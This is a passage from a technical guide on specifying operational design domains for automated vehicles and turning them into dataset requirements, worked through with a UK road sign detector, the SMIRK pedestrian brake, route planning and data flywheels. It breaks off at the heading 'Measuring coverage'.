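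Software may shrink the image further. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) describes resizing large images to 640 × 640 pixels before detection. If this reduces the wide-angle image to a third of its size, the pedestrian is 4 pixels tall. The paper distinguishes image limits set by the operating environment from those set by technical choices such as resizing. A collection team needs to know both, or it may record distant pedestrians whom the network cannot detect.

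Mounting height also matters because it changes where a pedestrian appears in the image. On a flat road, a level camera at height a shows the feet of a pedestrian at distance d as f × a / d pixels below the horizon, where f is the focal length in pixels. For someone 20 metres away, this is 108 pixels for a car's camera at 1.3 metres and 208 pixels for a shuttle's camera at 2.5 metres. A network that learned from the car's images to judge distance by the position of the feet would place the shuttle's pedestrian at about 10 metres, half the true distance. Recordings from an ordinary car may therefore be a poor substitute for recordings from the shuttle, even on the same street at the same moment.

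The sensors also determine which conditions belong in the ODD. In *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*, Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri used the CARLA driving simulator to measure how far ahead two sets of sensors could detect a vehicle. A camera alone could detect it at 204.8 metres by day but only 135.0 metres at night. Adding lidar raised the night figure to 193.4 metres. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires at least 150 metres for driving at 130 km/h, so at night only the vehicle with both sensors meets the requirement.

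Eichenseer and colleagues responded by excluding night driving at speeds up to 130 km/h for the camera-only vehicle. This seems broader than their result supports, because the regulation sets different distances for different speeds, and 135 metres could be enough at lower speeds. Setting a lower speed limit at night would instead preserve more of the ODD. The figures come from a simulation of a single village scene, so they illustrate the method and shouldn't serve as real limits. But they show why a team can't finalize the list of conditions before choosing the sensors.

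SAE International's definition of an ODD can fairly be read as excluding the camera, since a camera isn't an operating condition. ISO has an annex on "operational design conditions", a wider term that includes aspects of the vehicle itself. For data collection, the choice of term hardly matters as long as the crew receives descriptions of both the operating conditions and the camera. It is practical to keep these in separate chapters of one document, so the team can change the lens without rewriting its description of the town.

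*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that boundaries defined for the whole system don't always correspond to boundaries in the data. For example, no fixed level of brightness or contrast corresponds to 2.5 mm/h of rain, since a bright street in steady rain may give a clearer image than a gloomy one in drizzle. Teams should therefore record the weather and also measure the image.

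Engineers may also change their description of the world when they discover limits in the images. Cappi and colleagues first defined an aircraft's approach to a runway by ranges for its distance, its angles to the runway and its orientation. They then found that their detector would struggle to choose between parallel runways, so they restricted the task to images in which a single runway is fully visible and only one runway could be the target. They noted that the designers of the whole system had to negotiate this restriction. Likewise, a shuttle team that finds it cannot detect pedestrians smaller than 12 pixels should tell whoever sets the vehicle's speed limit.

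### Recording assumptions and living with gaps

When the team writes its description, it won't know everything about the town, and some of the hardware may still change. It is tempting to fill the gaps with plausible entries, which soon become indistinguishable from facts. A supplier that reads "no trams" can't tell whether someone checked the streets or merely didn't think of trams. Each entry should therefore show what it rests on. An extract for the shuttle could look like this:

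| Attribute | Vague entry | Usable entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Good weather | Below 2.5 mm/h, averaged over 5 minutes | Design limit, to be confirmed in tests |
| Visibility | No fog | At least 200 m | Calculation from stopping distance, plus a margin |
| Sun | Daytime | All angles to the camera, including directly ahead | Fact: several streets run east to west |
| Speed | Urban speeds | Up to 50 km/h when dry, 30 km/h in rain | Design decision |
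| Trams | No entry | None in either district | Assumption from a city map; ask the council |
| Electric scooters | Pedestrians and cyclists | Present, with a class of their own | Assumption: a rental scheme may open next year |
| Camera | Front camera | 1,920 pixels wide, 60° field of view, 2.5 m above the road | Assumption: the supplier may change the lens |

Each assumption needs a person responsible for it and a date for checking it. The council can answer the question about trams in a day, so the team should ask before the first recording. It is safer to give scooters a separate class because the council can't answer that question yet. If the supplier changes the lens, the table shows which recordings the team has to reassess.

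Even a table with no open assumptions may be incomplete. According to ASAM, a description can be complete only relative to a reference, such as a published list of attributes. A program can check whether the description marks every attribute on that list as permitted, excluded or conditional. There is no accepted test for whether the list itself contains everything that matters, and ASAM notes that, according to PAS 1883, no such list can be exhaustive.

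AVSC argues that a third party can't determine a vehicle's complete ODD simply by testing the finished vehicle, because many of the limits reflect the manufacturer's own choices. Testers might drive through the town for a month without learning that the manufacturer never considered horse-drawn carriages.

In a restrictive description, a carriage that nobody listed is outside the ODD. A vehicle may still encounter one on the street, and it can respond properly only if it detects something unusual. The shuttle team can reduce such omissions by comparing several lists, walking the route in different seasons and asking bus drivers what they see there. These checks can reveal gaps but can't prove that none remain.

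### What laws and standards require

Regulators generally want an ODD description so they can judge the finished vehicle. Ünal and colleagues report that staying within the ODD is a legal requirement in many markets, including Germany. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, adopted in August 2022, covers the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. It requires manufacturers to describe the ODD and the system to recognize when it reaches the ODD's limits. Its data provisions mainly concern what the vehicle records in operation.

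A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems, which governments had scheduled for a vote in June 2026, also makes the manufacturer's ODD a basis for the safety assessment. Its particular emphasis is on monitoring vehicles in service. A manufacturer could therefore write a description that is adequate for an approval authority but too coarse to guide a recording crew.

Article 10(4) of the EU's AI Act comes much closer to requiring that data suit the place of use. For high-risk AI systems, datasets must take into account the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of the intended use, as far as the system's purpose requires. A dataset with no driving in snow would be hard to defend under this rule if the shuttle were meant for a snowy town.

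But the rule doesn't apply directly to type-approved vehicles, because the Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts AI systems covered by the EU's vehicle approval laws from most of its requirements, including Article 10. The Commission must take those requirements into account when it adopts new rules under the vehicle laws for AI systems that serve as safety components. Article 10(4) could therefore apply to an automated car through a future vehicle regulation, but a developer can't assume that existing regulations already include it.

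UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case for an autonomous product, which is the structured argument that the product is acceptably safe. The safety case has to address both the ODD and the data used for machine learning, so a reviewer can check whether the two match. Like other technical standards, UL 4600 is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

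ISO 21448 deals with hazards from a system's limited performance when nothing has broken, such as a camera's failure to detect a pedestrian in glare. According to slides by Jama Software (2025), a vendor of requirements-management tools, the standard's clause on specification and design is a source for the semantic input space of an AI system. Rabe finds that the standard still lacks explicit support for managing datasets. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), addresses that gap by having developers define the input space and then derive safety and data requirements for the AI system.

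## From domain description to data requirements: a road sign detector worked through

A domain description can list stop signs, heavy rain and low sun without specifying how many images of each to collect. ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't give those numbers either. ISO explains in the introduction that AI has too many uses in road vehicles, and changes too quickly, for one set of detailed requirements, so the document sets out principles to help each project make its own safety case for the AI.

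Hawkins's use case, which BSI published in January 2025, shows how developers might apply ISO/PAS 8800 to a camera system that detects road signs. It starts with a limit on missed stop signs and ends with five requirements for the images and a test of the trained model. It is instructive partly because the vehicle is for UK roads but the images come from Germany.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires of a dataset

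Under ISO/PAS 8800, a dataset has its own lifecycle. A team writes requirements for it, designs it, collects and labels the data, verifies and validates the result, and maintains it while the vehicle is in use. Verification checks whether the dataset meets its written requirements, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use. A dataset can pass verification and fail validation if the requirements are wrong.

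The team must be able to trace every dataset requirement to a safety requirement for the AI. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that this link has to work in both directions. An engineer can then find the images that support the stop sign requirement, and a manager reviewing an expensive week of recording in heavy rain can find out which safety requirement it supports and whether the team could cancel the recording if the vehicle no longer had to drive in such weather.

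The team also has to do a safety analysis of the dataset to identify shortcomings, their causes and their potential to violate a safety requirement. It then writes dataset requirements to prevent or reduce those shortcomings. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers can adapt established methods for this. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a group goes through the planned dataset with guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong", and might notice that it has no pedestrians at night. Fault tree analysis starts with a failure, such as a missed pedestrian, and works back to possible causes in the data. Failure mode and effects analysis starts with a fault in the data, such as a wrong label, and traces its possible effects.

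A HAZOP relies heavily on expert judgement, as Abbaspour and colleagues acknowledge. For the sign detector, the group would need someone who knows UK roads.

### From missed stop signs to a score of 0.90

Hawkins begins with a safety analysis of the whole vehicle, which sets how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles. To convert this limit into a permitted probability of missing any one sign, engineers need to know how many stop signs the vehicle will pass. If the limit were one miss per 1,000 miles and the vehicle passed 20 stop signs in that distance, it could miss 5% of them. If it passed 200, it could miss only 0.5%. Where the vehicle will operate therefore affects the safety requirement before anyone has considered the data.

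The camera records many frames of each sign as the vehicle approaches. Taking account of the frame rate, the number of detections the decision software needs and the stopping distance, Hawkins arrives at three safety requirements (SR) for the machine-learning component:

- SR1: it must detect stop signs on the vehicle's planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
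- SR2: it must not detect a stop sign where there is none, with a figure of 99% per frame.
- SR3: it must place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

SR2 is ambiguously worded, but it presumably requires that more than 99% of frames without a stop sign produce no false detection. At ten frames a second, this would permit almost one false detection every ten seconds. That rate is acceptable only if the decision software waits for several detections before braking.

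SR1 has a more serious weakness, because it counts frames and the original limit counted signs. A vehicle at 50 km/h takes 5.8 seconds to cover 80 metres, which gives about 58 frames at ten a second. A detector that misses three scattered frames of every sign scores about 95% and is unlikely to cause harm. But a detector that detects 19 signs in every frame and misses the twentieth entirely, perhaps because that sign has faded, also scores 95%, and the vehicle would drive past one stop sign in twenty.

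A limit on how often the detector may miss a sign within a few consecutive images would help. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) includes a limit like this for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. It requires that, in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, SMIRK misses a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one image.

Hawkins next turns the three safety requirements into a machine-learning requirement (MLR). MLR1 sets a minimum mean average precision of 0.90 for detecting stop signs. The first step in calculating this score is to measure the overlap between the detector's box and the annotator's, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 40 pixels square and one is 10 pixels to the side of the other, they share 1,200 pixels and cover 2,000, so the overlap is 0.6. Engineers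 commonly count a detection as correct if the overlap is at least 0.5.

The detector also gives each box a confidence value, and the test program ranks the boxes from most to least confident. At each correct box, the program calculates precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct). Suppose a test contains four stop signs and the detector finds three of them, with ranked boxes that are correct, correct, wrong and correct. Precision is 1, 1 and 0.75 at the three correct boxes and counts as 0 for the missed sign, so the average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69. Mean average precision is usually the mean of the average precisions for each object class.

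MLR1 names stop signs, which matters because a detector that scored 0.92 on the other 42 classes of sign and only 0.30 on stop signs would still have a mean of 0.906 over all 43.

According to Hawkins, mean average precision combines the concerns of SR1 to SR3 in a single number, but the team has to show that the chosen threshold satisfies all three. This would be difficult for a threshold of 0.90. A detector that finds 90% of the stop signs in a test and makes no false detections scores exactly 0.90, but it would fail SR1 if all those signs were within 80 metres.

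SR3 is also hard to guarantee this way. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,663 pixels, a sign 0.75 metres wide and 80 metres away is 15.6 pixels wide. If the detector's box is one pixel too wide and one too tall, the overlap can still be 0.88, well above 0.5. But software that estimates distance from the sign's apparent size would place it 4.8 metres too close, four times the permitted error. It would be safer to use mean average precision for comparing models and to test the three safety requirements separately.

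MLR2 requires the same score over a range of conditions. Hawkins selects six features by examining the operating environment and considering what machine-learning models handle badly:

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | None, 0°, 30°, 60° |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
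| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

"High" rain would still need a value in millimetres per hour. The team should also decide whether the detector has to reach 0.90 in each condition or only on average. An average would add little to MLR1, because good results on many easy images could make up for failures in fog.

### Five requirements for the images

Hawkins sorts dataset requirements (DR) by four criteria. Relevance means the data represent the operating environment and the vehicle's own sensors. Accuracy mainly concerns the labels and bounding boxes. Balance concerns the number of samples in each class, and completeness concerns whether the data contain the conditions listed under MLR2.

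| Requirement | Criterion | What the dataset must contain | What the example's team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR1 | Relevance | Images representative of those from the vehicle's camera | Uses a different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution |
| DR2 | Relevance | Only signs found on UK roads | Removes images of irrelevant German signs |
| DR3 | Accuracy | Boxes around the entire sign, including hidden parts | Trains the annotators and checks a random sample |
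| DR4 | Balance | Equal numbers of each sign in the UK's 2016 sign regulations | Merges rare wildlife warnings and discards surplus speed-limit images |
| DR5 | Completeness | Each viable combination of the six features | Adds synthetic images |

Some of these checks cover less than their requirements. Hawkins notes that DR1 includes the camera's position on the vehicle, but the check covers only performance and resolution. To save time and computing, the team also starts from a network already trained for a truck's perception system. Hawkins considers the driving scenes similar enough to reuse it. But the truck's training images also shaped the network, and the team checks none of them against DR1 to DR5.

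A box around the whole image satisfies DR3, because it always contains the entire sign. Borg and colleagues closed this gap in SMIRK by also requiring that a box be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest one that would fit.

Merging the wildlife warnings changes the list of classes but doesn't really meet DR4, which required equal numbers of each sign. The merge is reasonable if the vehicle should respond to all those warnings in the same way, but whoever designs that response has to agree. Tracing DR4 back to the example's safety requirements also shows that none of them mentions wildlife signs. A full project would presumably have requirements for other signs too, but if it had none for wildlife warnings, the team would have no safety reason to collect data on them.

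### German images for UK roads

The complete dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 classes of traffic sign, all from German roads. DR2 requires every sign in the images to be one found on UK roads, and the team meets it by deleting images of other signs. Deleting every image would also have met DR2, because it restricts which signs may be in the dataset but doesn't require any to be included.

DR4 requires UK signs, and deleting images can't supply them. For instance, the British give-way sign has the words "GIVE WAY" on it, whereas the German one is blank. If the dataset has no images of a British sign, deletion can equalize the number of images per sign only by removing every image.

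Signs that look alike in both countries can also have different meanings. "30" in a red ring means 30 miles per hour (48 km/h) in Britain and 30 km/h in Germany. A white disc with a black diagonal bar tells British drivers that the national speed limit applies. A similar German disc, with several thin bars, ends the preceding speed limits and overtaking bans, which leaves no speed limit on some motorways. Someone looking for irrelevant signs to remove could easily keep the German disc because it resembles the British one.

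The mismatch matters less for the example's own safety requirements, because stop signs are red octagons with the word "STOP" in both countries. But most signs appear on the right side of the image in Germany, where people drive on the right, and on the left in Britain. Mirroring the images would correct their position but reverse the lettering.

A HAZOP could have revealed the missing signs if the group had applied the guideword "no" to "signs found on UK roads". The team could then add a requirement such as "For every sign in the UK regulations that the vehicle must respond to, the dataset shall contain at least N images taken on UK roads." A dataset without British give-way signs would fail this requirement. The team would still have to derive N from the error rate it needs to demonstrate.

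*Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)*, a set of guidelines by engineers from French rail, aerospace and automotive organizations (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020), recommends writing a rigorous dataset specification before acquiring data, to prevent bias with respect to the task and the operational context. If the team had written a specification that named the UK, it would have known to send a car there, or at least to buy British images, before it paid anyone to label German ones.

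Hawkins's use case is meant to illustrate ISO/PAS 8800, and it describes only one pass through a process that a real project would repeat many times. The German images would also be valuable in a real project, because a network could learn from them how signs look at different distances and angles. The team could then add British images and test on British roads.

### Adding rain, fog and glare by computer

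When the team checks the dataset against DR5, it finds too few images with heavy rain. It adds synthetic images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare. It then inspects a random sample of the AI-generated images for relevance and accuracy.

Fog is the easiest of the three to calculate. A common model mixes each pixel's original brightness with the brightness of the fog:

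new brightness = t × original brightness + (1 − t) × fog brightness

Here t is the share of light that gets through, which is about e^(−3d/V) for an object at distance d in fog with visibility V. If visibility is 200 metres, a sign 80 metres away keeps e^(−1.2), or 30%, of its contrast. The program needs the distance to everything in the picture. A single camera doesn't measure this, so someone has to estimate it or take it from another sensor.

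Rain is more complicated because it causes drops on the lens, reflections on the road and spray behind lorries. A generative model can imitate all of these, but it may also alter the sign or produce a kind of rain that is rare in Britain. Inspecting a sample of the images would catch an altered sign more easily than the wrong kind of rain.

Hawkins also allows synthetic images in the verification data where the team can't obtain real ones. If the same program generated the rain in both the training and verification images, a good score might show only that the network had learned to handle that program's rain. Hawkins requires people outside the development team to create the verification data, but this helps less if they use the same software. A few hundred real images of British rain, kept for testing, would be a useful check.

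In the fog test, the selected model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. Hawkins mentions that the results could lead to a limit on fog in the ODD. The haze level is a test setting, so the team would first need to convert it into metres of visibility.

For their runway detector, Cappi and colleagues changed the ODD to suit the data. Their first image generator, Google Earth Studio, could not simulate bad weather or realistic nights, so they restricted the system to clear daylight. The restricted ODD at least described the dataset accurately. They accepted the restriction because they didn't consider it critical, but a company that had promised landings in rain would have needed other data. They later added a flight simulator that could produce bad weather, which made the restriction unnecessary. They deferred to future work the question of whether the synthetic images resembled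 real ones closely enough.

### What "viable" has to mean

DR5 requires samples of "each viable combination" of the six features. Without the word "viable", the number of combinations would be:

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728

Hawkins defines completeness as having the features present for all classes of sign. With 43 classes, there are 43 × 1,728 = 74,304 combinations, more than the roughly 52,000 images in the dataset. The team sets aside 20% of the images for internal testing, which leaves about 41,600, or 0.56 per combination. Even one image of each combination would teach a network very little, and fifty of each would require 3.7 million images.

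So "viable" has to exclude most of the combinations, but Hawkins doesn't define it. It could reasonably mean physically possible. Suppose the team decides that glare occurs only when rain and fog are no worse than low and it isn't dark. There are then 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 combinations of rain, fog and light without glare, and 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 with glare. Multiplying the total of 72 by the nine combinations of hidden parts and damage gives 648 per class, or 27,864 across 43 classes. The original 52,000 images would provide fewer than two for each, on average.

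This rule makes sense for glare from the sun, but oncoming headlights can also dazzle a camera on a dark, wet road. If the vehicle will drive at night, the team needs to restore some of the excluded combinations.

"Viable" could also mean inside the ODD, so a vehicle that stops operating in heavy fog would need training images only up to its fog limit, plus some test images beyond it. A third meaning, "easy enough to collect", would be dangerous because the team could call any gap in its dataset unviable and so always meet DR5. To avoid this, the team should write down its exclusion rules, with reasons, before counting the images.

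Even after sensible exclusions, a team can rarely collect many images of every combination. Borg and colleagues had 2,430 possible test scenarios for SMIRK's pedestrian detection and reduced them to 25 by requiring only that every pair of values occur together at least once.

### Different proportions for training and testing

DR4 requires equal numbers of each sign, but Hawkins adds that verification data should not be balanced this way. Extra stop signs in the training data help the network learn a rare sign that is dangerous to miss.

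A test, by contrast, has to estimate how the vehicle will perform on the road. A test set with equal numbers of each sign does this reliably only where all signs are equally common. The 2020 guidelines by Cappi and colleagues accordingly allow developers to over-represent difficult or critical situations in training data, but call for the proportions expected in operation in the data used to evaluate operational performance.

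A balanced test is still useful. It includes more stop signs than an ordinary sample of the same size would, so it measures their miss rate more precisely. The team can then calculate the overall miss rate if it knows how common each sign is in the UK.

Hawkins also adds difficult cases to the verification data, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. If the team reports a single score for these and the ordinary images, that score won't show how well the detector handles either. The 2020 guidelines treat difficult situations as additional tests, which suggests reporting the two scores separately.

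The guidelines also give a formula for the size of the test set. If a model makes mistakes on a share p̂ of n test images, its true error rate p satisfies the following with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

p ≤ p̂ + √[(2p̂ / n) × ln(1/δ)] + (2 / n) × ln(1/δ)

With 10,000 images, a measured error of 1% and δ = 0.001, the true error is at most about 1.5%. The bound is much looser for small groups of images. If the model makes no mistakes on 100 images in heavy rain, the formula guarantees only that its error in heavy rain is below 13.8%. The formula also assumes that the images are drawn independently from the target distribution, so German images cannot provide this guarantee for British roads, however many are collected.

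### The same method for a pedestrian brake

Borg and colleagues worked through similar steps in more detail for SMIRK, using AMLAS, a University of York method that Hawkins helped develop. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) has teams write data requirements, generate datasets, analyse whether they are sufficient, and then justify the requirements in an argument that states assumptions, trade-offs and remaining uncertainties.

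SMIRK's ODD is deliberately small, limited to rural roads in clear daylight with the sun overhead, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the team wrote 20 dataset requirements under the headings relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. A traceability matrix shows which machine-learning requirements 19 of the 20 support. It omits the requirement for images both with and without pedestrians, which the team included mainly to match earlier work and to answer questions assessors might ask.

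The team started from the proportions in deadly accidents between vehicles and pedestrians, then raised the share of women in the dataset to reduce a possible gender bias. Men aged 20 or over make up 39% of Sweden's population, account for 57% of these accidents, and make up 50% of the dataset. A real braking system would need a separate test with the proportions of pedestrians that drivers encounter.

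One completeness requirement is that the data include all types of pedestrian in the ODD, which in the simulator's catalogue include children. The dataset includes a child only in the verification data. The network trained on two men and one woman. It still detected 99.4% of children within 80 metres, perhaps because the simulated scenes were so simple, but its results were much worse beyond that distance. A requirement of this kind should specify whether it applies to the training data, the test data or both.

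The SMIRK documents also show why engineers should compare the numbers in a requirement and its linked test, as well as checking that the link exists. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences. On the verification data, the complete component had them in 2.3%, which fails the requirement, but the results table lists this as a pass because it uses a limit of 3%. The detector alone had a rate of 0.13%, so nearly all of these misses came from an added safety mechanism that rejects unfamiliar images.

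### Properties that the four criteria leave out

Abbaspour and colleagues take nine dataset properties from ISO/PAS 8800: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Independence and temporality would add to the sign example. Independence means preventing information from leaking between datasets, and temporality covers the ageing of data. DR2 and DR4 refer to sign regulations from 2016, so the team would need to check the dataset again whenever the UK introduced a new sign.

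The sample requirements from Abbaspour and colleagues are easy to verify but specify little about where the vehicle will operate. One requires at least 10,000 fully annotated images for training and validation. A program can check this in seconds, but it would accept 10,000 images from Germany wherever the vehicle will operate. Abbaspour and colleagues want reviewers to confirm that the number is adequate for the target ODD, but they don't show how to calculate it. Another requirement allows only pedestrians who are at most 70% hidden. If the vehicle will meet people who are 80% hidden behind parked cars, whoever defines the ODD needs to know that the training data exclude them.

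Abbaspour and colleagues also checked the documentation of several public datasets against the nine properties. For KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, three widely used driving datasets, they found explicit evidence of correctness, integrity, traceability and verifiability, but only partial evidence of completeness and representativeness. Publications often described the data as "diverse" without setting coverage targets or comparing the data with the conditions of intended use. A team that uses one of these datasets therefore has to compare the data with its own description of where the vehicle will drive.

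## Planning the collection and measuring what it covers

A team should check what existing recordings contain before it sends out a recording car. *Towards Safer Cities* (Kroth, Martinez and Peters, October 2026) does this for a truck and a tram in Darmstadt, Germany, and uses the result to choose where to drive. Most public datasets come from passenger cars, whose drivers don't have to worry about low bridges or where a trailer will swing.

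### From a turning truck to a recording route

The researchers begin with the scenarios the truck will encounter in its work: turning at junctions, driving alongside other road users, reversing, and passing parked vehicles and roadside objects. They then break each scenario into its parts. A tight turn, for example, involves two narrow streets, a trailer that cuts across space the cab didn't use, and possibly a cyclist in that space.

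Together, these parts form the target ODD for the dataset. The truck's target ODD includes compact roundabouts, narrow junctions, low bridges, overhanging branches and construction sites, with pedestrians and cyclists nearby. Speeds stay below 50 km/h, and the researchers pay particular attention to driving below 10 km/h because many of the difficult situations arise at low speed.

A tram shares part of this ODD. Where rails run along an ordinary street, a truck fitted with sensors can record most of what a tram would encounter. It can't record on separate tram tracks, and it can seldom record in pedestrian zones, which trams cross every day but trucks often may not enter. The researchers therefore focused on streets with rails and tram crossings, where recordings are useful for both vehicles. Even there, the truck is an imperfect substitute because it can steer around a badly parked van,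 while a tram has to wait.

The next step is to examine existing datasets. nuScenes contains 1,000 urban scenes from Boston and Singapore, recorded from a car. TruckScenes contains 747 scenes recorded from a truck in Bavaria, mainly for journeys between freight hubs. Researchers used the vehicle's position throughout each recording to look up its surroundings in OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain. They found four roundabouts in nuScenes and ten in TruckScenes.

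They then searched the map of Darmstadt for places to record. Within 10 km of the central square, the map shows 66 stretches of road tagged as roundabouts and open to trucks. Several stretches can belong to the same roundabout, and merging them leaves 33 roundabouts. The researchers also found 49 tram crossings, most in neighbouring Griesheim, and some junctions where both roads are only about 2.5 metres wide. They drove a truck through selected places. After such a campaign, a team compares the new recordings with the ODD again and adds whatever is still missing to the next plan.

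The roundabout counts show a clear gap in the existing data. The evidence is weaker for narrow junctions and tram crossings, because the researchers counted them in Darmstadt but didn't report how many the existing datasets contain. The map also needs checking. European trucks can be up to 2.55 metres wide, so if the map gives a street's width as 2.5 metres, either the map is wrong or the street is outside the ODD of a truck that wide.

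Small technical choices can also change the domain. The roundabout search leaves out roads that trucks may enter only to make a delivery or reach an address. This probably makes sense for a research truck that makes no deliveries, but an automated delivery truck would use such roads every day, so its developers would have to include them in the search.

### What a team can plan and what it has to wait for

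OpenStreetMap shows where a roundabout is but not when a cyclist will ride around it. *Towards Safer Cities* rates how easily a team can plan for each part of a recording:

| Part of the recording | Ease of planning | Source of information |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle and sensors | Very easy | The team's own choice |
| Road layout, signs and signals | Very easy | OpenStreetMap |
| Roadside structures | Easy | OpenStreetMap |
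| Weather and light | Moderate | Open-Meteo, a weather service |
| Roadworks and other temporary changes | Hard | None |
| Other road users and their behaviour | Hard | None |

The last two ratings are a little pessimistic. Many councils announce roadworks in advance, and a crew that needs to record children crossing the road can drive past a school when lessons end, although it can't control what the children do. Light is easier to plan for than weather, because a team can calculate the sun's position years ahead.

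Recording a rare condition takes much less driving if the crew plans its trips around it. Suppose a motorway system must work in heavy rain, which falls during 2% of driving hours in its region, and its developers want 50 hours of recordings in it. If the crew drives without regard to the weather, this takes about 50 / 0.02 = 2,500 hours, or 156 working days for two cars that each record for eight hours a day. If the crew drives only when heavy rain is forecast, and encounters it for a quarter of the driving time, it needs about 200 hours.

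Combinations of conditions take longer to collect. If 30% of the driving is at night and heavy rain falls 2% of the time, equally by day and by night, heavy rain at night makes up 0.6% of the hours. Collecting 50 hours of it would take about 8,300 hours of unplanned driving. A quota in hours can also overstate coverage, because 50 hours from one wet fortnight include fewer different roads and kinds of spray than 50 hours from 20 separate storms. The plan should therefore also set a minimum number of days and places.

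For rare events, distance is often a more convenient measure than time. If an event occurs on average once every 10,000 km, and each occurrence is independent of the others, the chance of meeting it at least once in d kilometres is:

1 − e^(−d / 10,000)

If a condition occurs at random, on average once every 10,000 km, driving 10,000 km gives only a 63% chance of meeting it at least once. A 95% chance requires 10,000 × ln 20, or about 30,000 km. But a network can't learn much from one example, and a 95% chance of meeting the condition at least ten times requires about 157,000 km.

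The same calculation limits what a team can conclude from not encountering something. After 30,000 km without a horse-drawn carriage, it can be 95% confident that carriages appear less than once per 10,000 km on those roads, but not that there are none. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (Fadaie, 2019) reprints a similar calculation by RAND, an American research organization. A company would have to drive automated vehicles 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers.

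### Choosing routes, quotas and images

The shuttle team can drive every street in its two districts, in both directions and at different hours. Staying inside this boundary, or geofence, makes every kilometre relevant, and repeated visits show how a street changes. But the training data will contain the same shopfronts and parked cars hundreds of times. A few days of driving in similar towns would add variety. The developers of a car sold across a continent have to collect data over a much wider area, and can't visit most of its roads.

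Abbaspour and colleagues treat route planning as a sequence of decisions in which the team tries to meet as many dataset requirements as possible in the fewest kilometres. The value of a route therefore depends on what the team has already recorded. Suppose route A meets three open requirements in 40 km and route B meets five in 100 km. Route A is better, with 7.5 requirements per 100 km against 5. If two of the requirements are common to both routes, route B is worth only 3 per 100 km after the team has driven route A, and the team should look for a third route. The full calculation also includes the costs of storage, annotation and training.

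The team must also decide whether to record conditions in their natural proportions or to set quotas. If it records natural proportions, most of its effort goes to ordinary driving. In the rain example, 2,450 of the 2,500 hours contain no heavy rain. But the recordings also show how common each condition is, which a crew that drives only in storms can't measure. A sensible compromise is to use quotas for most of the training data and reserve some drives, at random times and on random routes, for testing and for estimating the deployment distribution.

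At ten images a second, 2,500 hours of driving produce 90 million images per camera, far more than anyone will label. Choosing images at random is simple but finds few rare objects. If a wild animal is visible in one image in 100,000, the recordings contain about 900 such images, but a random selection of 100,000 would include one on average. An engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* described having to mine recordings for animals. The engineer's team could also select more images from night or snow if the model did badly in those conditions.

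Much of this mining can be automated. Abbaspour and colleagues describe software that filters recordings by metadata, by map location, and by how well their images match a text phrase. A neural network converts images and phrases into lists of numbers that are similar when the image matches the phrase, so an engineer can search for "deer beside the road". Because text search finds only what someone thought to look for, a team can also select the images on which its current model is least confident. These may include objects that nobody listed.

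Images chosen using the model's output are useful for training but give a misleading test score. A detector that makes mistakes on 2% of ordinary images might make them on 30% of the images where its confidence is lowest. The main test set should therefore be chosen at random.

Synthetic images are another option for situations that are difficult, expensive or unsafe to stage, and real recordings help make them realistic. Waymo (2022) says it used weather data from its vehicles' sensors to evaluate and improve its weather simulations, which let it work on bad weather all year round.

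### What a data flywheel finds and misses

Vehicles already in service can supply new examples. In the data flywheel that Abbaspour and colleagues describe, a program identifies likely mistakes in the vehicles' recordings and sends them to annotators. Engineers retrain the model on the corrected examples, install the new version in the vehicles, and repeat the process with the mistakes that remain.

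Tesla, Aurora and the Chinese company Momenta all have such systems. By early 2026, Tesla's had collected data from more than 9 billion miles of driving under human supervision. Waymo uses a separate model called the Critic to flag poor driving in more than 100 million autonomous miles, and engineers feed these cases into a simulator for further training.

The program usually has no correct labels to compare with the model's output, so it relies on indirect signs of a mistake. These signs include low model confidence, an image that differs greatly from the training data, conflicting camera and lidar results, and a human driver braking when the software didn't.

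These signs reveal some mistakes far more often than others. Suppose a shuttle's camera misses 100 pedestrians against a low sun and 100 chains hung across car park entrances. The lidar detects 90 of the pedestrians but only five of the thin chains. If the flywheel relies on disagreement between the two sensors, the annotators receive 90 examples of missed pedestrians and five of missed chains, and the team may wrongly conclude that the camera rarely misses chains.

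A flywheel also collects data only from the places and conditions in which the vehicles drive. A service that stops for snow records hardly any driving in snow, and a fleet in a town without trams records no trams. Even when the program flags an unfamiliar object, annotators may have no suitable class for it, as with electric scooters. Someone still has to decide where the first vehicles will drive and what the annotators should distinguish.

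### Measuring coverage

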